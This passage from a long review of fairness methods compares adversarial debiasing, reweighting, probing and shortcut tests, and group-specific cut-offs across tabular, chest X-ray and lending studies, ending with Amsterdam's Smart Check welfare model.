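Parikh and colleagues first tried to remove patients' sex from models that diagnose chest X-rays. They used two versions of gradient reversal, one aimed at complete removal and the other at class-conditional invariance, with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds. Neither version worked, and probes still predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for ordinary models. For edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the complete-removal version had an equalized-odds gap of only 0.03, so an auditor who looked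 only at error rates might have concluded that sex had been removed.

They also compared 51 configurations of various methods on the edema task, with one seed each. Some hid sex at the cost of accuracy. Training against several adversaries at once worked much better than training against one, and at its strongest it lowered the probe's AUC to 0.52. Diagnostic AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 across the strengths tested, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary model. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that standard gradient reversal is a particularly weak way to use an adversary.

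The main experiments used normalizing flows, which need no adversary to remove the information. A flow estimates how likely each possible representation is in each group, so training can match the two distributions directly. If the estimates are good, they also set an upper limit on how well any classifier could guess the group, which is much better evidence than one adversary's failure. For complete removal on the Adult data, the limit was a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

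To widen the difference in base rates, the researchers removed half of the people with the outcome from the group that had it less often. In Adult, these were high-earning women. The table shows averages over three seeds, with results for four of the seven tasks:

| Data | Training | AUC for outcome | AUC of best probe for group | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
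| | Complete removal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census, sex | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Complete removal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Compas, ethnicity | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| | Complete removal | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
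| X-rays (edema), sex | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | Complete removal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The aim was to remove group information completely, but a little remained, since the probes still predicted group membership better than chance. The parity gap nearly vanished in every task, as the theory predicts. On the Dutch data, error rates that had been almost equal across groups became very unequal, and the model became much less accurate. The equalized-odds gap rose in four of the five tabular datasets but fell in Compas and both X-ray tasks, so removing group information doesn't always make error rates less equal.

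The results also depend on the cut-off. These use the cut-off that best separates people with and without the outcome, which on Adult was about 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap on Adult is 0.06 with complete removal, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, but the debiased model then predicts a high income for very few people of either sex, which leaves little room for a gap.

The class-conditional results are less certain than they appear in the table, which reports an average equalized-odds gap of 0.08 for this method on Adult. An appendix gives the gaps for individual seeds as 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. Several other datasets show smaller discrepancies. The two sets of figures may come from different configurations. The appendix figures for complete removal match the table, so the main argument against complete removal is unaffected.

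Part of the loss in accuracy comes from removing information about the protected attribute from the whole representation. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also tried equalizing only the distribution of final scores, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues' adversary does. The fairness results were similar, but the AUC for the outcome was 0.81, compared with 0.71 when they altered the whole representation. A lender that wants parity in its own decisions therefore has little reason to alter the representation, unless it plans to share it or reuse it for something else.

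### The case for partial removal

Supporters of adversarial debiasing can argue that it is useful even if it removes only some of the information about group membership. An ordinary model often encodes more of this information than it needs, and may use it as a shortcut. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarially trained networks still leaked some of it, but less than networks trained without an adversary. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), gradient reversal cut a probe's AUC for gender from 0.746 to 0.542. The AUC of a probe for the outcome fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but the two results come from different adversary strengths, so they don't show that one model achieved both.

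Parikh and colleagues largely accept this reply. They suspect that earlier studies found benefits because the methods had not removed all of the information, and they recommend that a model encode only the minimum needed for accurate and fair predictions. Partial removal also lowers the error bound. If the invented lender accepted a gap of 0.1 in selection rates, the minimum sum of its two error rates would fall to 0.2.

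Their X-ray experiments provide some of the best evidence for stopping partway:

| Strength of removal | Edema: diagnostic AUC | Edema: equalized-odds gap | Enlarged heart: diagnostic AUC | Enlarged heart: equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.102 | 0.848 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.088 | 0.841 | 0.070 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.019 | 0.845 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.048 | 0.840 | 0.051 |

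At medium strength, the gap in error rates nearly disappeared with hardly any loss of accuracy, but increasing the strength further brought some of the gap back. Calibration also suffered. For edema, the difference between the sexes in how far predicted risks were from actual rates rose from 1.3 to 6.2 percentage points. These models also used normalizing flows, so an adversary might not do as well.

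The best removal strength varies between datasets, so it has to be found by testing. On the Dutch data, weak removal barely changed the equalized-odds gap, and strong removal made it much larger. On Adult, removal without regard to the outcome increased the gap at every strength tested.

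## Using probes and adversarial training as a test of reliance

An auditor can test for reliance by varying how strongly an adversary affects training. The auditor trains many copies of a model so that their representations contain different amounts of information about group membership, then checks whether the copies with more of this information are also less fair. Incomplete erasure is a serious weakness when an adversary is used to correct a model, but it matters less in this test because the copies only have to differ in how much information they contain.

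Researchers have developed these tests mainly on medical images, from which models can infer patients' demographic attributes better than doctors can. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a simple probe on a frozen model predicted these attributes from 480 chest X-rays more accurately than three experienced radiologists did.

### What a probe's accuracy means

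An auditor can train a probe by freezing a finished model, such as one that detects a disease, and replacing its last layer with a new one trained to predict the protected attribute. Only the new layer learns, so its accuracy on new patients measures how much the model's existing representation reveals about the attribute.

A probe's accuracy means little without benchmarks. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained a model to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in X-rays, then trained a probe to predict age from the model's representation. The probe's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained from the start to predict age. The effusion model therefore kept some information about age, but far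 less than the X-rays contain.

Probing everyone together can also miss information about the protected attribute. After Parikh and colleagues tried complete removal on the Adult data, the best probe's AUC for sex was 0.58 overall but 0.85 among people with the same recorded outcome.

A model can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose the invented lender's model represents each applicant by two numbers, income and debt, and bases the score on income minus debt. Members of group A earn $10,000 more than members of group B on average but also owe $10,000 more, and the groups are otherwise alike. A probe that adds the two numbers can often predict which group someone belongs to. But the two differences cancel in the model's score, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

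Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this point with coloured shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the information. Earlier research on language supports this conclusion. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered linguistic properties with up to about 80% accuracy from models whose training task did not require them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the representation and measuring how much worse the model performs on its main task.

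Finding both encoding and unfairness in a model doesn't prove reliance either, because the unfairness may come from the test data. Glocker and colleagues set a model's cut-off so that it would miss 20% of patients who had something wrong with them. For Black patients in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford, the figure was 23%. When they resampled the test data so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figure fell to 20%. But even after resampling, the model still detected a smaller share of effusion cases among Black patients (72%) than among white patients (78%).

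### Shortcut testing step by step

Brown and colleagues wanted a test that works even when the attribute has a real connection to the disease, as age often does. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. What counts as considerable is up to the user. Their procedure for effusion and age was:

1. Add a second output to the model, so that it predicts both effusion and age from one representation.
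2. Choose a number $c$ and train the shared part of the network on $g_P + c\,g_A$, where $g_P$ is the gradient for predicting effusion and $g_A$ the gradient for predicting age. A positive $c$ puts more age information into the representation, zero gives an ordinary model, and a negative $c$ is gradient reversal.
3. Train models at 25 values of $c$, five times each from different random starting points, for 125 models in all.
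4. Freeze each model, train a new probe for age, and record its average error in years.
5. Measure how well and how fairly each model detects effusion, and drop any with an AUC below 0.8.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness.

Separation, the measure of unfairness, is based on how fast the true and false positive rates change with age. A value of 0.01 means performance changes by about 10.5% per decade of life, and zero means no steady rise or fall with age.

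A larger age error means that the representation contains less information about age, and a larger separation means that the model is less fair. If the model uses age as a shortcut, removing age information raises the age error and lowers the separation, so the two should be negatively correlated.

The researchers ran the procedure on the original data and on two altered versions. In one, they dropped mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which strengthened the link between age and disease. In the other, they balanced the ages.

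| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The test gave the expected result both when the researchers created a shortcut and when they removed one. The same experiment is strong evidence that a probe's accuracy does not show how much a model relies on age. Models whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years encoded age about equally well. Among these, the models trained on balanced data had a mean separation of 0.0016, or a 1.6% change in performance per decade, while those trained on data with the strengthened link had a mean separation of 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

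The result on the original data is weaker. Models with less age information were slightly fairer but detected effusion less well, and poorer detection can itself make a model look fairer. The cut-off of 0.8 limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The p-value also depends on how many copies the auditor trains, so a small p-value may reflect a weak effect tested with many copies. Brown and colleagues say that their test detects whether a shortcut is present, but not how strong it is.

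### Race in X-rays and age in skin images

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a model for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, relied on race, using X-rays of Black and white patients from CheXpert. They measured encoding by the probe's AUC for race, which rises with the amount of information, so the positive rank correlation of 0.469 indicates a shortcut. In the age test, a shortcut gives a negative correlation because the probe's error falls as information increases. Some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, which made them candidates to replace it.

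In a model that recognized skin conditions, by contrast, the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.177, which was not significant (p = 0.075). Without this test, an auditor would probably have blamed an age shortcut, because patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne changed by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of this change, such as acne that looks different in older patients, too few examples of it, or unreliable labels.

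This doesn't completely rule out a shortcut. A correlation of −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and it might have been significant with more copies of the model. It is safer to conclude that age encoding is unlikely to be the main cause, so an adversary is unlikely to fix the problem.

### What happened at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They covered four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined), and used six training methods, including adversarial ones. For each model, they compared a probe's AUC with the gap between groups in the more harmful error, usually a missed disease.

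Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations ranging from 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". They compared models trained on the same data, so their result is compatible with that of Brown and colleagues, who found that encoding was a poor guide when they compared models trained on different data. But the models in Yang and colleagues' study differed in training method and settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of reliance than a test that deliberately varies the encoding.

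Correction worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. Ordinary models for cardiomegaly missed cases at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial and worst-group training could close this gap with similar overall accuracy. However, for the label "no finding", calibration differed more between groups in the fairer models.

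The improvement did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness at the hospital that supplied the training data and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and weak in three more. For example, a model trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays wrongly cleared women and men at about the same rate there, but on the Boston data the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

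A hospital that chooses an outside model because it had the smallest gap in the developer's tests might therefore find a larger gap among its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that picking the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals on average, and that adversarially trained models did best. Their very small p-values come from comparing bootstrap resamples, so they overstate how certain this advantage is. Still, the finding means a probe can be used to warn that a model may be less fair at a new hospital, as well as to detect reliance.

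### Removing information from a frozen model

Recent research has looked for tests that don't require retraining the whole network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. They used linear regression to predict each number in a frozen representation from a patient attribute, and subtracted the predictions. Then they retrained only the small classifier that makes the diagnosis and measured how much its AUC fell. Averages over six models and ten X-ray findings included:

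| Attribute | Probe's AUC | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to recover contributed least to the diagnoses. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in these falls, and differences between models explained almost none. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors start with the attributes most strongly associated with the outcome in local data.

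Removing race also left the gap between racial groups in diagnostic AUC almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. But AUC is a poor measure for testing whether race encoding causes the gap, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group. If a model lowered every Black patient's risk score by the same amount, it would miss more disease in Black patients without changing their AUC. A linear method mostly removes this kind of uniform shift.

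*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured error rates instead and did find an effect. The study erased linear information about age, sex and race from frozen representations of CheXpert images. With one foundation model, the rate at which patients were wrongly cleared had been 16.7 percentage points higher for those under 40 than for the largest age group, and erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. With another model, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Patients over 80 had slightly fewer such errors than the largest group before erasure and slightly more afterwards. Results for race were too uncertain to support a conclusion. A nonlinear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly in the second model after erasure, so neither study tested what would happen if all the information were gone.

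### Telling a shortcut from a real resemblance

Accuracy may fall after erasure for two reasons. In glaucoma detection, the model may have been using age as a shortcut to guess who has the disease, or erasing age may also have erased genuine signs of the disease, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc at the back of the eye. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Ritvij Sharma, 2026) distinguishes the two by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, then erasing age and sex again. Age and sex no longer predict disease among these pairs, so if the model was using a shortcut, erasure should no longer reduce accuracy. If the disease really resembles ageing, erasure should still reduce it.

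The invented lender's records show how this works. Suppose district is the only number in the model's representation, so erasing group means erasing district. The auditor pairs each approved applicant with a refused applicant from the same group, as far as the numbers allow. The table shows how much erasure lowers the AUC for predicting approval:

| Records | All applicants | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
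| Original, where district predicts nothing within each group | 0.09 | 0 |
| Changed, where district also predicts approval within each group | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Matching shows that the whole drop in accuracy on the original records came from group. On the changed records, some of the drop remains after matching because district itself helps predict the outcome.

Ritvij Sharma applied the test to 12 combinations of foundation model, dataset and disease. Erasure reduced AUC in all 12, by between 0.008 and 0.090. After matching, the test could not distinguish any of the remaining reductions from zero, so Sharma attributes all 12 original reductions to shortcuts. Matching on age alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in four cases, because the model was using sex.

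The test needs a baseline because erasing anything can reduce accuracy. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex reduced accuracy on matched patients by 0.023. Erasing directions calculated from randomly reassigned ages and sexes reduced it by 0.024, so the first drop is not evidence that the model relied on age and sex at that layer.

The conclusion that every drop in performance came from a shortcut is less secure than it sounds. When Ritvij Sharma planted an artificial resemblance to age in the data, the test detected it, but the classifier rebuilt much of the erased signal from other numbers in the representation, so the test could miss a smaller, real resemblance. When Sharma planted an age shortcut instead, the test wrongly detected a resemblance in three of six trials on one of the two models.

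### Combining many detectors

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one software package. Many need only the representations, the outcomes and the protected attributes, so an auditor can run them without retraining the model. The package counts how many methods flag a problem, on the theory that agreement among them is more reliable than any one result.

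Calibration is important because three of the methods reported a problem every time on artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated these false alarms. Since those three always reported a problem, the rule in effect required agreement from only four of the other nine. On MIMIC-CXR, five or six of 13 methods flagged sex, but after the researchers excluded the unreliable methods, only two or three of the remaining ten did.

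The package's linear probes detected sex but not race, while other methods flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the representations encode race nonlinearly. However, Kim and colleagues' linear probes recovered race from the same hospital's X-rays with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.90. The difference may be due to sample size, since Kim and colleagues had over 180,000 images for that task and Cajas and colleagues had about 1,500, or to the threshold for reporting a problem.

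If most detectors measure whether an attribute is encoded, their agreement doesn't establish that a model relies on it. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that their results indicate a potential risk but don't show that a model uses the attribute or that anyone is harmed.

### Access, fairness measures and the deployed model

Shortcut testing requires the training data, the code, patients' protected attributes and enough computing power to train perhaps a hundred models. A developer may have all of these, but an outside auditor rarely does. Tests on frozen models need much less, but they still require access to the model's internal representation. An auditor who has only the model's scores can check whether they rise with age among patients who don't have the disease, as Ritvij Sharma also did. This can reveal dependence on age but not its source. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space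 via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to look for a finished model's shortcuts in the pixels of images, but its evidence is also correlational.

The answer also depends on the fairness measure. In a model like Parikh and colleagues' for the Dutch census data, an auditor who varied how strongly the model encodes sex could find that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness in selection rates but less in error rates. Brown and colleagues chose separation because age can itself affect disease, so they didn't expect equal rates of diagnosis across ages. They advise involving subject experts and patient groups in this choice. Their version of separation would miss a model that performs equally badly for the youngest and oldest patients and better for those in between, because it detects only a steady rise or fall in performance with age.

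Finally, the retrained copies share the deployed model's design and data, so a correlation among them is evidence about the training process, but the deployed model may by chance encode more or less of the attribute than they do. Later changes to the model can matter even more. Ritvij Sharma partly retrained a foundation model on a small glaucoma dataset in which the healthy patients were younger. Its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A hospital that tested the model before adapting it and checked only its accuracy afterwards would have missed the change.

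## How far the two methods reduce disparities in controlled comparisons

Researchers usually evaluate a correction by training a model with and without it on the same records, then comparing the two versions on records not used in training. For reweighting and adversarial debiasing, the results range from no improvement to nearly equal treatment. The two methods are hard to rank because none of the recent studies described here tested both on the same type of model.

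### Adversarial debiasing on census records

A particularly poor result for adversarial debiasing comes from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, which proposes a rival method. The rival adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the two groups' scores move apart. The researchers trained a neural network on the Adult data to predict income and compared women with men. Their main results average ten random splits of the data. The table gives means and standard deviations, with gaps in percentage points:

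| Correction | Accuracy (%) | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the gap in mean scores | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |
| Adjusting decisions by group after training | 80.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

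Adversarial debiasing reduced accuracy by four points and did not change the average gap in selection rates. The gap had a standard deviation of 7.5 across runs, so the method probably narrowed it considerably in some runs and widened it in others, and a developer who trained the model only once could have reported either a success or a failure.

Other researchers did much better with adversarial debiasing on the same data. Zhang and colleagues nearly equalized error rates between women and men and kept 84.5% accuracy. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) repeated its test of the method with 50 different sets of random choices, each time dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn. When adversarial debiasing was set to achieve an impact ratio of 1, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.0% on Adult, from 70.6% to 69.8%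 on German Credit and from 66.3% to 65.9% on Compas. A "fairness adjuster", which corrects a finished model's output instead of retraining the model, had accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of adversarial debiasing on all three datasets.

The accuracy margin of 0.07 points on Adult is a confidence interval for the average of 250 results, while the table shows the spread between individual runs, so the two can't be compared directly. Converted to a standard deviation, the margin is about 0.6 points, roughly half the 1.3 in the table.

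### Reweighting on eleven datasets

The evidence on reweighting is also mixed. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, with three kinds of weights on the training records: equal weights, weights from Kamiran and Calders' formula, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. They used nine public datasets and two from a Los Angeles hospital that screens new mothers for depression, with 20 random splits of each.

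The genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights. Each set has one weight, between 0 and 2, for every combination of group and outcome. The algorithm trains a model with each set, keeps the sets with the best trade-offs between performance and fairness, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce new ones. After 50 generations it has tried 1,000 sets.

Saini and colleagues scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered between accuracy and fairness. Kamiran and Calders' weights did no better overall than equal weights, whether fairness was measured by the gap in selection rates or in false negative rates. The evolved weights beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets when the goals were accuracy and equal selection rates, but on only two when the fairness goal was similar false negative rates.

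The comparison gives the genetic algorithm an advantage. Its best results came from 1,000 different weightings, while those of each other method came from 1,000 reruns with the same weights. The researchers also chose the best trade-offs using the test data, so some of them may be due to chance. A method that narrowed a gap but lost accuracy could get the same score as one that did neither, so the result for Kamiran and Calders' weights doesn't mean that they left the gaps unchanged.

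Saini and colleagues also show how a gap in selection rates can narrow without helping anyone. In their example, a model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person in B and still nobody in A. The gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy stays at 67%, but one of the two people in B who are no longer accepted deserved to be.

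### A lender in southern Europe

Benchmarks like Adult don't involve lending decisions, but *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. The study is a July 2026 preprint, and a later version appeared in the journal *Risks*. It tested the models offline on past applications, so no applicant's decision changed.

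The lender had no data on ethnicity, so Alcarva combined applicants' surnames with their neighbourhoods to identify a disadvantaged "Group A", about 23% of applicants. The study trained three types of model and tried a different correction on each:

| Model | Correction | Impact ratio, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reweighting | 0.67, 0.85 | 0.734, 0.723 |
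| Gradient boosting | Adversarial debiasing | 0.61, 0.84 | 0.783, 0.765 |
| Neural network | Reversing some borderline decisions | 0.58, 0.81 | 0.792, 0.774 |

All three corrections raised the ratio above four-fifths and lowered AUC by one to two points. The neural network had the worst initial ratio, 0.58, but Alcarva tried neither reweighting nor adversarial debiasing on it. Alcarva applied adversarial debiasing to a model with an initial ratio of 0.61 and reweighting to a different model that started at 0.67, so their nearly equal final ratios don't show that the methods are equally effective.

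The results come from a single split of the data, and the study doesn't report how much the corrected models' results vary. The test set contains about 4,000 applicants, roughly 900 of them in Group A. With samples of that size and the reported approval rates, the true ratio after reweighting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.0.

Those approval rates are hard to believe. The study reports that the original logistic model approved 11.4% of Group A and 17.1% of everyone else, but also that it approved 69.3% of the applicants outside Group A who would have repaid. Since most applicants repay, those approvals alone would put the approval rate outside Group A above 55%. The two lower figures would make more sense as the shares of applicants predicted to default, but then the model would have refused Group A less often than everyone else.

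According to the text, group membership was never an input, but the published coefficients for the logistic regression include one for Group A. If the model did use group membership, the initial gap isn't evidence of proxy discrimination. The study also describes an adversary that takes the model's internal representation as input, but gradient boosting builds a sequence of decision trees and has no such representation. Alcarva doesn't explain how the adversary worked.

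The figures, if accurate, also suggest that reweighting narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the approval rate for people outside Group A. The reported gap and ratio imply that this rate fell from about 17% to 14%, while Group A's stayed close to 12%.

### Why the results disagree

Tuning explains some of the disagreement. The Cauchy-Schwarz researchers tried 15 strengths for their own penalty, from one millionth to 150, but only ten for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues found that poor settings easily spoil adversarial training, so the choice of settings may explain much of the adversary's poor result here.

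The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers varied how finely it compares the groups' scores, the gap in selection rates on Adult ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points. The largest gap was wider than the gap with no correction. At the setting the researchers recommend, the gap was 20.3 points, far above the 2.4 in their main results, and they don't explain the difference.

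Two of the smallest gaps in that experiment came from models with an accuracy of 24.8%. That is also the share of high earners in the data, so these models probably predicted a high income for almost everyone. A fair comparison of gaps therefore requires models with similar accuracy.

Results also depend on how the data are randomly split, especially in small datasets. On Compas, which has 6,172 records, the uncorrected network's gap between racial groups was 17.2 points, plus or minus 4.2. A correction tested on a single split could appear to remove several points by luck. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) proposes estimating, from one round of cross-validation, how much a different split of the same data would change the results.

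The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. In the Cauchy-Schwarz comparison, the penalty on mean scores produced the table's smallest gap in selection rates but its largest gap in true positive rates. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compared ways of reducing age bias on Adult, Compas and a bank-marketing dataset. No method was best throughout, and performance depended partly on which measure of bias the researchers were trying to reduce.

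Many comparisons rely on the same flawed datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975, and errors in its coding make it impossible to determine applicants' sex reliably. Compas has biased measurements, and some of its inputs reveal the outcome. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, avoided both datasets for these reasons. Instead of Adult, which dates from 1994, they mainly used much larger census data from 2018.

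### Separate cut-offs for each group

Cruz and Hardt tested whether any of the elaborate corrections improved on a simple one from 2016, which takes an ordinary model's scores and gives each group its own cut-off. A developer can choose the cut-offs to equalize selection rates or, as in this study, error rates. Many later papers claimed to improve on this method, but Cruz and Hardt argue that the comparisons were unfair in two ways.

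One problem was that researchers often required the cut-offs to make error rates exactly equal, while allowing their own methods to leave a gap. Exact equality lowers accuracy because every group must have error rates that are achievable for all groups. It may also require deciding some applicants' outcomes at random. Cruz and Hardt instead relaxed equalized odds by limiting the gap between any two groups' error rates. They found the most accurate cut-offs within that limit and repeated this for a range of limits.

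The other problem was that the methods started from models of different quality. A new method that uses a better underlying model may seem to correct disparities better when it only predicts better. Cruz and Hardt therefore removed the correction from each model's decisions by choosing the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the underlying scores are, so that models with and without corrections can be compared.

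One study trained 1,000 models on each of five census tasks, covering 20 combinations of model and correction with 50 random settings each. Including versions with only two racial groups and a test on health-care survey data, it trained about 11,000 models. For each task, the researchers took the model with the best underlying scores and varied its cut-offs by group. At every permitted gap between groups, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

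The study didn't test Kamiran and Calders' weights or adversarial debiasing. The closest methods it included were exponentiated gradient reduction, which reweights the records repeatedly, and a method that tries to remove group information from the representation. Exponentiated gradient reduction was among the better corrections but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. The representation method could make error rates nearly equal, but it lost a lot of accuracy.

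On three of the five census tasks, the best underlying scores came from a model trained with a correction, perhaps partly because some correction methods use much more computing power. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. On images or text, an ordinary model's scores may be further from the best possible, and the theory behind the method gives less reason to expect cut-offs to be enough.

Later results don't clearly overturn the finding. The fairness adjuster's results were close to those of adversarial debiasing, which is consistent with the finding, although the adjuster does more than choose cut-offs. In the Cauchy-Schwarz table, adjusting decisions by group gave 80.3% accuracy and the penalty gave 83.3%, with similar gaps in true positive rates. But the paper reports only one version of the adjustment and doesn't state how large a gap it allowed, so this may be another comparison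 of the kind Cruz and Hardt criticize.

The legal difficulty is that the decision then depends openly on group membership. Suppose the invented lender keeps its blind model's scores, 0.54 for the South and 0.36 for the North, and wants to approve 45% of each group. In group A, it approves 225 of the 400 Southern applicants by lottery and refuses everyone in the North. In group B, it approves all 100 Southern applicants and 125 of the 400 in the North, again by lottery:

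| District | Chance of approval in A | Chance of approval in B |
|---|---|---|
| South | 56% | 100% |
| North | 0% | 31% |

Separate cut-offs raise the impact ratio from 0.25 to 1, but applicants with identical scores now have different chances because of their group. In the United States, this is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the European Union, separate cut-offs would risk counting as direct discrimination. The French banking and insurance supervisor also emphasizes that a disparity isn't necessarily discrimination (ACPR, 2026). A lender therefore can't assume that the original gap justifies separate cut-offs.

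Separate cut-offs also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Reweighting and adversarial debiasing can use group membership only in training, so two applicants with the same inputs get the same score. A lender may therefore choose one of these two methods even if separate cut-offs would be more accurate. In the United States, this reduces the legal risk but may not remove it, given the Justice Department's position on race-neutral changes.

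## Welfare and hiring models corrected before deployment

Controlled comparisons usually test a corrected model on records from the same source as its training data. A deployed model scores new people, whose records may look different. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. In two cases, both the correction and what followed are well documented. Amsterdam reweighted a model that screened welfare applications, and the US company pymetrics retrained its hiring models until they passed the four-fifths rule.

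### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Its model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score and flagged any that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings or visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean automatic refusal.

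Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documentation and tested it over eight months. None of the model's 15 inputs was a protected attribute, although the designers knew that some could be proxies. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the inputs covered applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and previous benefits.

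The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to a June 2025 MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

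Lighthouse calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

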